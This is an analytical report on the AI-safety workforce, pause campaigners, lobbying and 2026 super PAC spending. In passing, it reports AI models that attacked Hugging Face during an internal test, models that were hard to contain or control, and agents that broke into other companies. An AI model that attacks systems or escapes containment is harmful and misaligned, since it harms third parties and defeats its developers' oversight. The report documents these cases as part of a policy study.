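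Another common defence is that the alternative would be worse. On resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that its staff understood the risks but believed no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building powerful AI safely. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it makes sense to want the most careful company to get there first. The argument's weakness is that every company can believe this about its rivals, and if they all do, they will race each other.

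Some researchers also think that only powerful AI can do the research needed to make its successors safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a version of this argument in September. If the argument is right, a safety researcher needs to work where the strongest models are. But Pachocki also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

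Critics reply that research meant to make AI safe often makes it easier to sell. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways and also a better product. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. OpenAI then used it to turn a language model that was awkward to use into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

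Another objection is that people worried about AI helped create the companies now competing to build it, and that each attempt to build a more responsible company has added another competitor. Ideas about AI safety played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. When researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, many people in the safety movement encouraged engineers to join them, and wealthy allies invested. Anthropic began with internal research and cautious demonstrations, but later sold its models to large companies and the military.

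Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the critics more support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this, and that it won't slow down on its own. Many safety researchers fear self-improving AI more than anything else, and those at Anthropic work for a company whose commercial success depends on it.

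Their pay may also make it harder to object. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which the company attributed to its growing staff. People who own shares have a reason to want the company to do well, even if some later give the money away. Those who speak out can lose their jobs, although it is often hard to tell why someone was dismissed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

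Much of this dispute depends on what a company would do if its safety staff left. If it would have to slow down, those who stay are helping it to race, but if it would carry on with less supervision, their departure would make everyone less safe.

OpenAI's behaviour after its models attacked Hugging Face suggests that it would keep developing AI even if some of its safety researchers resigned. Several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the attack crossed that threshold. It shut down the unreleased model involved, but on 28 August, soon after the attack, it began training another that was much more powerful than its best public model. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to stay, since resigning probably wouldn't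 stop the company, but its quick return to training also suggests that they can prevent little by staying.

The value of the work therefore depends a good deal on the kind of work it is. A test that shows whether a model is deceiving its makers is useful to the company, and also to regulators and campaigners if the company lets researchers publish the results. Research that makes a model more obedient helps sales immediately, but it helps prevent a catastrophe only if the method still works on much more capable systems.

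### What do staff say they want?

The closest thing to a vote by company staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, so signing it does not count as campaigning to stop AI.

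The statement had 1,171 signers at one point, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who signed it, later put the number at about 1,337. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count had signed, more than 900 signers would remain. Some of those do safety work at Meta and other companies that Olson didn't count, but most signers probably have other jobs, so worry about the speed of AI development extends well beyond the safety teams.

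Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them. Some comments on the statement go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Since both Gao and the head of Anthropic could sign the statement, we can't tell from the signatures how many of the others want a halt. We also can't tell what the non-signers think, and they are the large majority. The signers number only about one-eighth of even the 11,000 employees in Olson's count.

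The signers' main reason for involving governments is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each would still gain by racing if the other slowed down, and lose ground by slowing down if the other raced. Both therefore race, which neither wanted. An agreement solves the problem only if each company can check that the other is keeping to it, so the signers ask for technical tools as well as rules.

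A researcher can oppose a halt at one company and support a halt at all of them without contradiction. A survey that asked "Do you want a pause?" would miss this distinction. Surveys about danger don't show whether researchers want a halt either. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Someone could give that answer and still think that a pause was unworkable, or that it would let a less careful country take the lead.

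Staff became more outspoken in the autumn. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on AI oversight, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour, but he stayed at the company. Coxon had urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway".

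David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches, and he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson criticizes how the company works, and someone could accept all of his criticism without wanting AI development to end.

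The clearest evidence that some employees want a halt is Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others said companies should stop training new models entirely.

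Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show what share of the staff holds either view, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The demand is much stronger than the one in the July statement, and the people making it have seen models that their critics haven't. Several employees at frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

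Employees were also debating a compromise in which the companies would use their strongest models only internally. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would do much less to protect against a model that escapes, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

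## How many people lobby and campaign for a living?

As of December 2026, probably between 100 and 200 people lobby or campaign for a living to reduce the danger from AI, and perhaps 50 of them want AI development halted. Nobody seems to have counted campaigners separately, so both figures start from McAleese's September 2025 list. He labelled nine organisations "advocacy", and together they have 79 full-time-equivalent staff, about 7% of his total of 1,100.

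| Organisation | FTEs, September 2025 | Asks for a pause or ban? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 20 | Yes |
| The Future Society | 18 | No |
| Future of Life Institute | 10 | Yes |
| ControlAI | 10 | Yes |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 5 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | No |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | No |
| CeSIA | 5 | No |
| International AI Governance Alliance | 1 | Unclear |

The four organisations that ask for a pause or ban have 45 full-time-equivalent staff between them, 4% of the total. Some of the others come close to asking for one. For example, The Future Society and CeSIA, a French safety centre, helped organise a call in September 2025 for international "red lines", which would forbid some uses and behaviours of AI but let development continue.

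PauseAI can't have paid salaries to all 20 of the full-time equivalents that McAleese counts. It spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, budgeted $260,000 a year in late 2024 to pay three people, and at that rate PauseAI could have paid two or three. PauseAI had hired two contractors by 2025. Its leadership team at the time had about twenty members, which may be where McAleese's figure comes from. Most of them must have been unpaid, and they probably didn't all work full-time.

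Since December 2025, PauseAI has had a paid chief executive, directors for organising and communications, and several country organisers. Its French branch also employs its own staff. Eight paid people is a reasonable guess for the whole federation.

| Step | Change | Paid campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations labelled "advocacy" | | 79 |
| PauseAI at 8 paid staff instead of 20 | −12 | 67 |
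| Encode, which McAleese labels "governance" | +7 | 74 |
| PauseAI US, at its 2024 size | +3 | 77 |
| Groups missing from the list (a guess) | +30 | 107 |
| Growth at 21% a year to December 2026 | +29 | 136 |

The 30 is the least reliable number in the table. It covers Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and several smaller groups, none of which McAleese listed. The total also includes the Future Society and the AI Futures Project, which mostly write reports and forecasts. Leaving them out would lower it to about 107. The same calculation for the groups that want a halt gives 46.

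### What the main groups do

ControlAI, a British non-profit, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write policy proposals and present them to politicians. MIRI had spent two decades on technical research before its leaders concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. McAleese's lists show its technical work ending in 2024 and a five-person advocacy team starting the same year. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for a worldwide halt in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

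The Future of Life Institute is the richest of the groups that want a halt, because of a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It publishes open letters, makes grants and builds alliances. One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations coordinate their policy work and develop campaign messages. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", an aim that many people who don't fear extinction could share.

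Three American groups lobby for regulation without asking for a halt. The Center for AI Safety lobbies through a separate Action Fund. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign and now works on state and federal bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, based in Washington, lobbies Congress. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, also leads Public First, the largest election network on the safety side.

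The separate political arms exist because of American tax law. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and do some election work, but gifts to it are not deductible. A super PAC can spend all its money on elections. A group that wants all three advantages needs three legal entities, which makes its total staff and budget hard to add up from outside.

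### PauseAI's money

In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, which would keep its executive team and pay for two training conferences. With about $1 million it could hire two more regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising, and start building branches in Asia. With about $3.5 million it could afford five regional organisers, senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, and its first paid advertising.

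PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. He raises money for the group, so his forecast deserves some discount. But because PauseAI's budget is low, the forecast would be cheap to test. Even the largest of the three budgets is less than a quarter of what the safety side's super PACs spent to help one candidate for Congress.

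PauseAI did not close in October, and it still organised its London march in late November. It is unclear how much money its new supporters have brought in since September. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and that new money would be useful within weeks. Gates has worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded a campaign group, so this is an appeal for support as well as a report. Still, it suggests that September's surge in support had not yet solved the funding shortage.

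PauseAI US had a similar scare two years earlier. In November 2024 it received nothing in the main round of a fund it had counted on, and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It asked for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025, and one donor gave it a bitcoin, then worth about $90,000. Salaries were nearly nine-tenths of its planned spending, so without new funding it would soon have lost its staff. Bills in Congress can take years, and planning a campaign for one is hard with only a few weeks' money.

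### Briefings, bills, letters and advertising

Asking for a meeting is the cheapest way to lobby. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US met staff from 16 congressional offices between August and November 2024, and often found that the staff had never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI. In Germany, PauseAI's volunteers and staff have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. ControlAI has gone furthest with this method. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though their support did not commit them to vote for anything.

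Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference that PauseAI held there in February 2026. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but said she needed more public support. Another, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI law through the parliament, suggested extending the law's code of practice towards limits on development once models pass certain capability levels. That was a good result for an afternoon's work by a tiny organisation, though his suggestion was still far from becoming a rule.

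Some groups help write bills and then argue for them in the legislature, which in California is called sponsoring a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode both sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Under the bill, companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

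During the hearings on SB 1047, PauseAI US ran workshops to help its supporters write to legislators. PauseAI has since built a tool that sends a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Its first campaign with the tool, timed for India's AI summit in early 2026, involved 12 national branches and produced thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. It is hard to point to any policy that changed as a result.

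The theory behind letter campaigns is that politicians count letters more than they read them, because a voter who makes the effort to write may remember the issue at the next election. If so, a tool that removes most of that effort also makes each letter weaker evidence that the voter cares. PauseAI's French branch estimates that its supporters used the tool to send more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers in a campaign about jobs. At a minute each, those emails would take one person about two working days, and an experienced parliamentary office can probably tell that they took little effort.

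In 2024 a prospective donor asked PauseAI US, in effect, whether there was any point in a small group lobbying for a pause when larger ones were already lobbying for something more achievable. Holly Elmore, its director, replied that a bigger demand makes the moderate groups' requests look reasonable, which students of social movements call the radical flank effect. De Simone added that most of the other groups worked on domestic rules, while PauseAI US argued for an international treaty. The usual objection to Elmore's argument is that an extreme demand can also discredit the moderates by association. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI.

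Paid advertising needs far more money than the other three methods. PauseAI has relied on press coverage, and super PACs have bought most of the advertising on the safety side. The most expensive case is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. The industry's main super PAC network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which also gives the Public First figure. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

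That makes the campaign a failure by the usual measure. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future didn't get much for its $8 million either. The fight may have pushed both leading candidates towards regulation, or most Democrats in Manhattan may already have wanted it.

### How they compare with the industry's lobbyists

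American law requires most paid federal lobbyists to register, and their employers or clients to report what the lobbying costs every quarter. But someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying needn't register, and the rules don't cover organisers who ask the public to write to Congress. The register therefore omits a good part of what the groups above do, and would omit PauseAI's email campaigns completely.

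About 3,400 registered lobbyists worked on AI-related issues in Washington in 2023, most of them for companies and trade associations. That is roughly 25 times the estimate of 136 paid campaigners worldwide, and the number of lobbyists has probably risen since. The count includes anyone who lobbied on an AI issue, such as AI in medical billing for a hospital chain, so it doesn't measure how many lobbyists oppose safety rules. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, which is 40 times what PauseAI spent in all countries in its first three years.

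Some of the industry's lobbying also overlaps with the campaigners'. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would help American companies compete with Chinese ones. A lobbyist who argues for all of these proposals spends part of their time on AI-risk work and the rest on ordinary commercial lobbying, and disclosure forms don't separate the two.

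### What the super PACs spent

Election spending is the one area where the safety side has outspent its opponents. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by 6 November 2026, according to a Transformer tracker cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Committees that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Stan cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

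None of these totals is final. Committees had until 3 December to report what they spent around election day, and some figures conflict. In South Carolina's Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network in federal records, while press reports put the amount at $4.8 million.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one federal law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. In February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, less than a quarter of the planned amount.

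*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the network's setbacks. The network reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another big donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

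Public First's money comes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs that back candidates from across the political spectrum (Axios, 2026). Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which brings the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40%.

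Anthropic says that both of its gifts were for public education and policy work, and that neither can be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group with $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections. By June, Public First Action had at least $60 million from other donors. Some people at Anthropic also gave directly to the super PACs, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

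It is hard to say whether this money should count as the campaigners' or the industry's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's gifts together with those from OpenAI and the investors, and finds that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. On that view, two parts of one industry are competing for influence over the same politicians. Leading the Future's supporters add that regulation protects companies that are already large, and Anthropic is one of the largest. But Anthropic is asking for rules that could delay its own models. Judged by purpose, as elsewhere in this count, Public First does AI-risk work, but it depends heavily on a company that other campaigners want to stop.

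Two smaller committees are harder to classify. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Democratic strategists, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, created Tomorrow Together. Hashim and Irwin call both committees safety PACs. Gage calls them populists, because they object to who controls AI more than to the technology. If Gage is right, they belong mostly to the general opposition to AI. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million. Subtracting both from the $44.4 million leaves about $39 million for Public First and its allies.

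### What the money bought

| Network | Spending on races | Result on 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First and allies | about $39 million | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Leading the Future and allies | about $28 million | Lost nearly every competitive race |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million announced | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million by mid-October | All five candidates it opposed lost |

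Most of this money went into the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Public First and Leading the Future had spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. A week before election day, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general election races that either party could win. Sledge attributes this to the committees noticing how unpopular AI had become.

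Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. But in Florida's 25th district, its candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported.

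The winners Public First backed included Wiener, who won a seat in Congress, and three other Democrats. Of the Republicans it backed, four lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Party explains these results better than AI does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Most Republicans who received money from either side of the AI fight lost.

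The two populist committees' perfect record looks less impressive for the same reason. Both opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so their eleven defeats involved only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, is better evidence that the spending had some effect, but a single case is weak evidence.

Win rates are easy to inflate, because a super PAC can spend a little on dozens of candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a 92% success rate but won only 10 of 18 competitive races. White's best-known figure, $250 million of spending by crypto and AI together, also needs care, because $170 million of it was crypto's. So does the finding in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) that the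 two industries' side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, since it also combines crypto and AI.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results were largely due to the general opposition, and Public First's advertising contributed little to them.

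None of the four networks campaigns for a halt to AI development, so the election money did very little directly for people who want one. At PauseAI US's 2024 salaries, the $44.4 million would have paid about 500 campaigners for a year, more than ten times the number now working for a halt. The clearest support for a ban came from Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who in October called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. A pro-AI group spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, who lost.

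## How many volunteers, protesters and supporters are there?

Most people who campaign for a halt to AI development are unpaid and do it in their spare time. Tens of thousands signed up with PauseAI's British branch in September 2026, but its largest march since then drew about 1,000 people at most. Earlier in the year, only about 100 of its supporters turned up reliably. A reasonable guess is that there were a few hundred dependable volunteers worldwide in mid-2026. There are probably more now, but nobody has published a newer figure.

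### How the London protests grew

Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI's British branch, told Foot that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people at its first protest outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. Growth was slow at first. PauseAI's event page lists ten people as having attended a London protest on 21 November 2024, timed for an AI safety summit in San Francisco. By mid-2025 the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

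On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI counted more than 300 people, and Pull The Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) of marching with "thousands", which is at least four times Pull The Plug's figure.

For these protests, Miller estimated the most people present at any one time, so the figures leave out those who came late or went home early. The February crowd was too big to see all at once, and Miller considers even the estimate of 300 highly uncertain. PauseAI and Pull The Plug brought about equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the marchers came with PauseAI. Miller thinks 150 is a little low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups and many people came for both groups.

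Mills, writing for the website Auton AI News, put attendance at PauseAI's march on 21 November 2026 at around 1,000. PauseAI described the march as its largest so far, and the number may be the organisers' own. No established news organisation seems to have confirmed it. The Turkish state news agency reported "hundreds", which could mean anything from 200 to just under 1,000. The march was probably bigger than February's, but 1,000 is best treated as the top of the range.

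Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull The Plug's March Against the Machines also drew hundreds, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026). Thirty-five of them had come by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about how much water the data centre would use in a drought. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the march's demands were regulation and democratic control, so most of the crowd belongs to the general opposition to AI.

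### Is attendance growing exponentially?

Miller's progress report, *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), put the doubling time of PauseAI's protests at about seven months. If that trend had continued from February, the crowd on 21 November would have been:

300 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 710

Attendance had doubled every five months since February if 1,000 people came, or about every twelve months if 500 did. If the lower figure is right, the surge of support in September had no visible effect on the size of the march.

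Miller told a reader that nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise. Attendance at a February 2025 protest was well below the trend because Miller was busy and put far less work into it. He said attendance always depended strongly on how much work went into organising. A larger crowd may therefore mean that more people are worried, or that organisers had more time to promote the protest.

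The exponential trend matters to PauseAI because it hopes a million people will march in Westminster and make a prime minister open talks on a global pause. A crowd of 1,000 that doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million. The plan assumes that an AI disaster short of extinction will suddenly frighten millions of people, and Miller doesn't expect to reach a million marchers by steady growth. Miller put the chance of such a disaster at about 30%, while a sceptical reader had suggested 10%.

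### Protests in the United States

Protests for a pause have been smaller in San Francisco, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. The largest recent one was in March 2026, when nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and xAI's under the banner "Stop the AI Race". They included academics and former employees of AI companies, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

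On the morning of Thursday 17 September, nine days after an Anthropic researcher's resignation put human extinction in the headlines, about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A working day is a bad time to draw a crowd, but if the surge had brought thousands of San Franciscans into the campaign, more than two dozen should have been able to attend.

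The most widespread protest was a national walkout on 20 October. A non-profit called Irreplaceable organised rallies across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the group that August, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the nurses' union National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

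About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200. New York may have drawn many more and a small campus fewer, so the true total could easily be half that or several times as much.

The walkout is also hard to classify. Its demand for a freeze makes it stop-AI campaigning, and its website quoted researchers who fear extinction. But the website also included objections to lost jobs, stolen work, climate damage and surveillance, and one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Many participants would probably have joined even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

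| Date | Event | People | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI protest, London | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| 21 November 2024 | PauseAI, London | 10 | PauseAI |
| By mid-2025 | Largest PauseAI protest in Britain until then | fewer than 50 | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| 28 February 2026 | Joint march, London | about 300 | PauseAI |
| March 2026 | "Stop the AI Race", San Francisco | nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
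| 17 September 2026 | Outside Dreamforce, San Francisco | about 24 | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, outside OpenAI only | about 24 | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | hundreds | Murden |

### What happened in September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He said he had heard the same people express fear in private, so this was not a marketing stunt. *Anthropic Researcher Quits As AI Learns To Hack Phones* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Coxon also pointed to "warning shots", recent cases in which AI agents had broken into other companies. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

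Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10%. The press soon merged Coxon's statement with Hubinger's. Foot, for example, wrote of "a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade". Coxon had given that date without a probability, and Hubinger's probability covered the next ten years, a period two to three times as long.

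More warnings followed within a week, and Irreplaceable collected several of them for its walkout. On 10 September, OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. On 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI.

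Five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. By 12 September, more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). A few days later, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings".

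It is not obvious why this resignation had such an effect. Both companies had already lost prominent staff over safety in recent years, according to the Associated Press in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had been public since July. No earlier resignation or rogue AI had brought in tens of thousands of supporters.

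The most likely explanation is that the hacking stories and the warnings made each other easier to believe. After the hacking stories, a warning about losing control described something that had already begun to happen. Hubinger's reply also made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, since Hubinger still worked at the company. Miller says the message suddenly "clicks". But the security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

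PauseAI's volunteers organised an emergency protest outside Downing Street within about a week. Huck reports that they included Laiba Rehman, the student who had suspended an astrophysics degree. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, and IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) to the Wednesday. Neither gives the crowd's size. Miller told Foot that without a pause, a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic".

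### How many of the new supporters stayed?

Nobody has published how many of September's recruits are still active, but the November march gives a rough idea of how many were willing to protest. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000. If 1,000 people marched and all of them had joined in September, they would be at most 5% of the new supporters. If 500 marched, they would be at most 2.5%. The shares would be lower if some of the marchers had joined earlier.

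Supporters can be active without marching. Someone in Aberdeen may have written to an MP and decided against a long journey to London. But Gates was still appealing for volunteers and money on 25 November, so the new supporters had not met the need for either.

People who fear extinction from AI may not come back after their first protest. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who believes that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence. The February march was the author's first protest of any kind, and it left them with "mixed feelings". Miller reports that a large share of the branch's members had never done any grassroots campaigning before. These members have no habit of going to protests, but Miller counts their inexperience as a strength because they interest journalists and put off fewer newcomers.

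PauseAI had half expected a surge like this. The writers Mark and Paul Engler call it a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than usual suddenly want to join a movement. In June 2026, PauseAI's leaders argued that only an existing movement can make use of such a moment, because there is too little time to build local groups once the crowd has arrived. The surge came three months later, when PauseAI had perhaps eight paid staff worldwide and was short of money.

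### From sign-up to organiser

The figures for PauseAI's British branch fall steeply as the commitment grows.

| Level of commitment | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up with the campaign | tens of thousands | September 2026 |
| Marched in London, including non-members | hundreds, or about 1,000 | 21 November 2026 |
| Turn up fairly reliably when asked | about 100 | early 2026 |
| Give more than three hours a month behind the scenes | about 20 | early 2026 |
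| Staff | a handful | early 2026 |

These figures come from different months, and the last three predate the surge, so dividing 20 by 20,000 is not a reliable way to estimate the share of supporters who do real work. The branch may have many more regular volunteers now.

Before the surge, the volunteers' work behind the scenes added up to very little. Twenty people each giving the minimum of three hours a month would have worked 60 hours between them, or about 0.4 FTEs, counting a full-time job as 35 hours a week (about 150 hours a month). Even at twice the minimum, they would have added only about 0.8 FTEs. Leaving them out of the estimate of 2,000 FTEs in AI-risk work therefore makes almost no difference.

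Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated British volunteers, or about 15 in each of the 650 constituencies. Those in each constituency could ask to meet their member of parliament together. If each volunteer gave five hours a month, they would do the work of about 330 full-time people, more than twice the estimated number of paid campaigners in the world.

When a reader asked how realistic this was, Miller gave it about a 20% chance before AI transforms society with the branch's funding and staff at the time, and about 50% with ten staff. Both estimates come from a fundraiser, and the starting point was low. If the number of volunteers doubled every seven months, a hundred would take almost four years to become 10,000.

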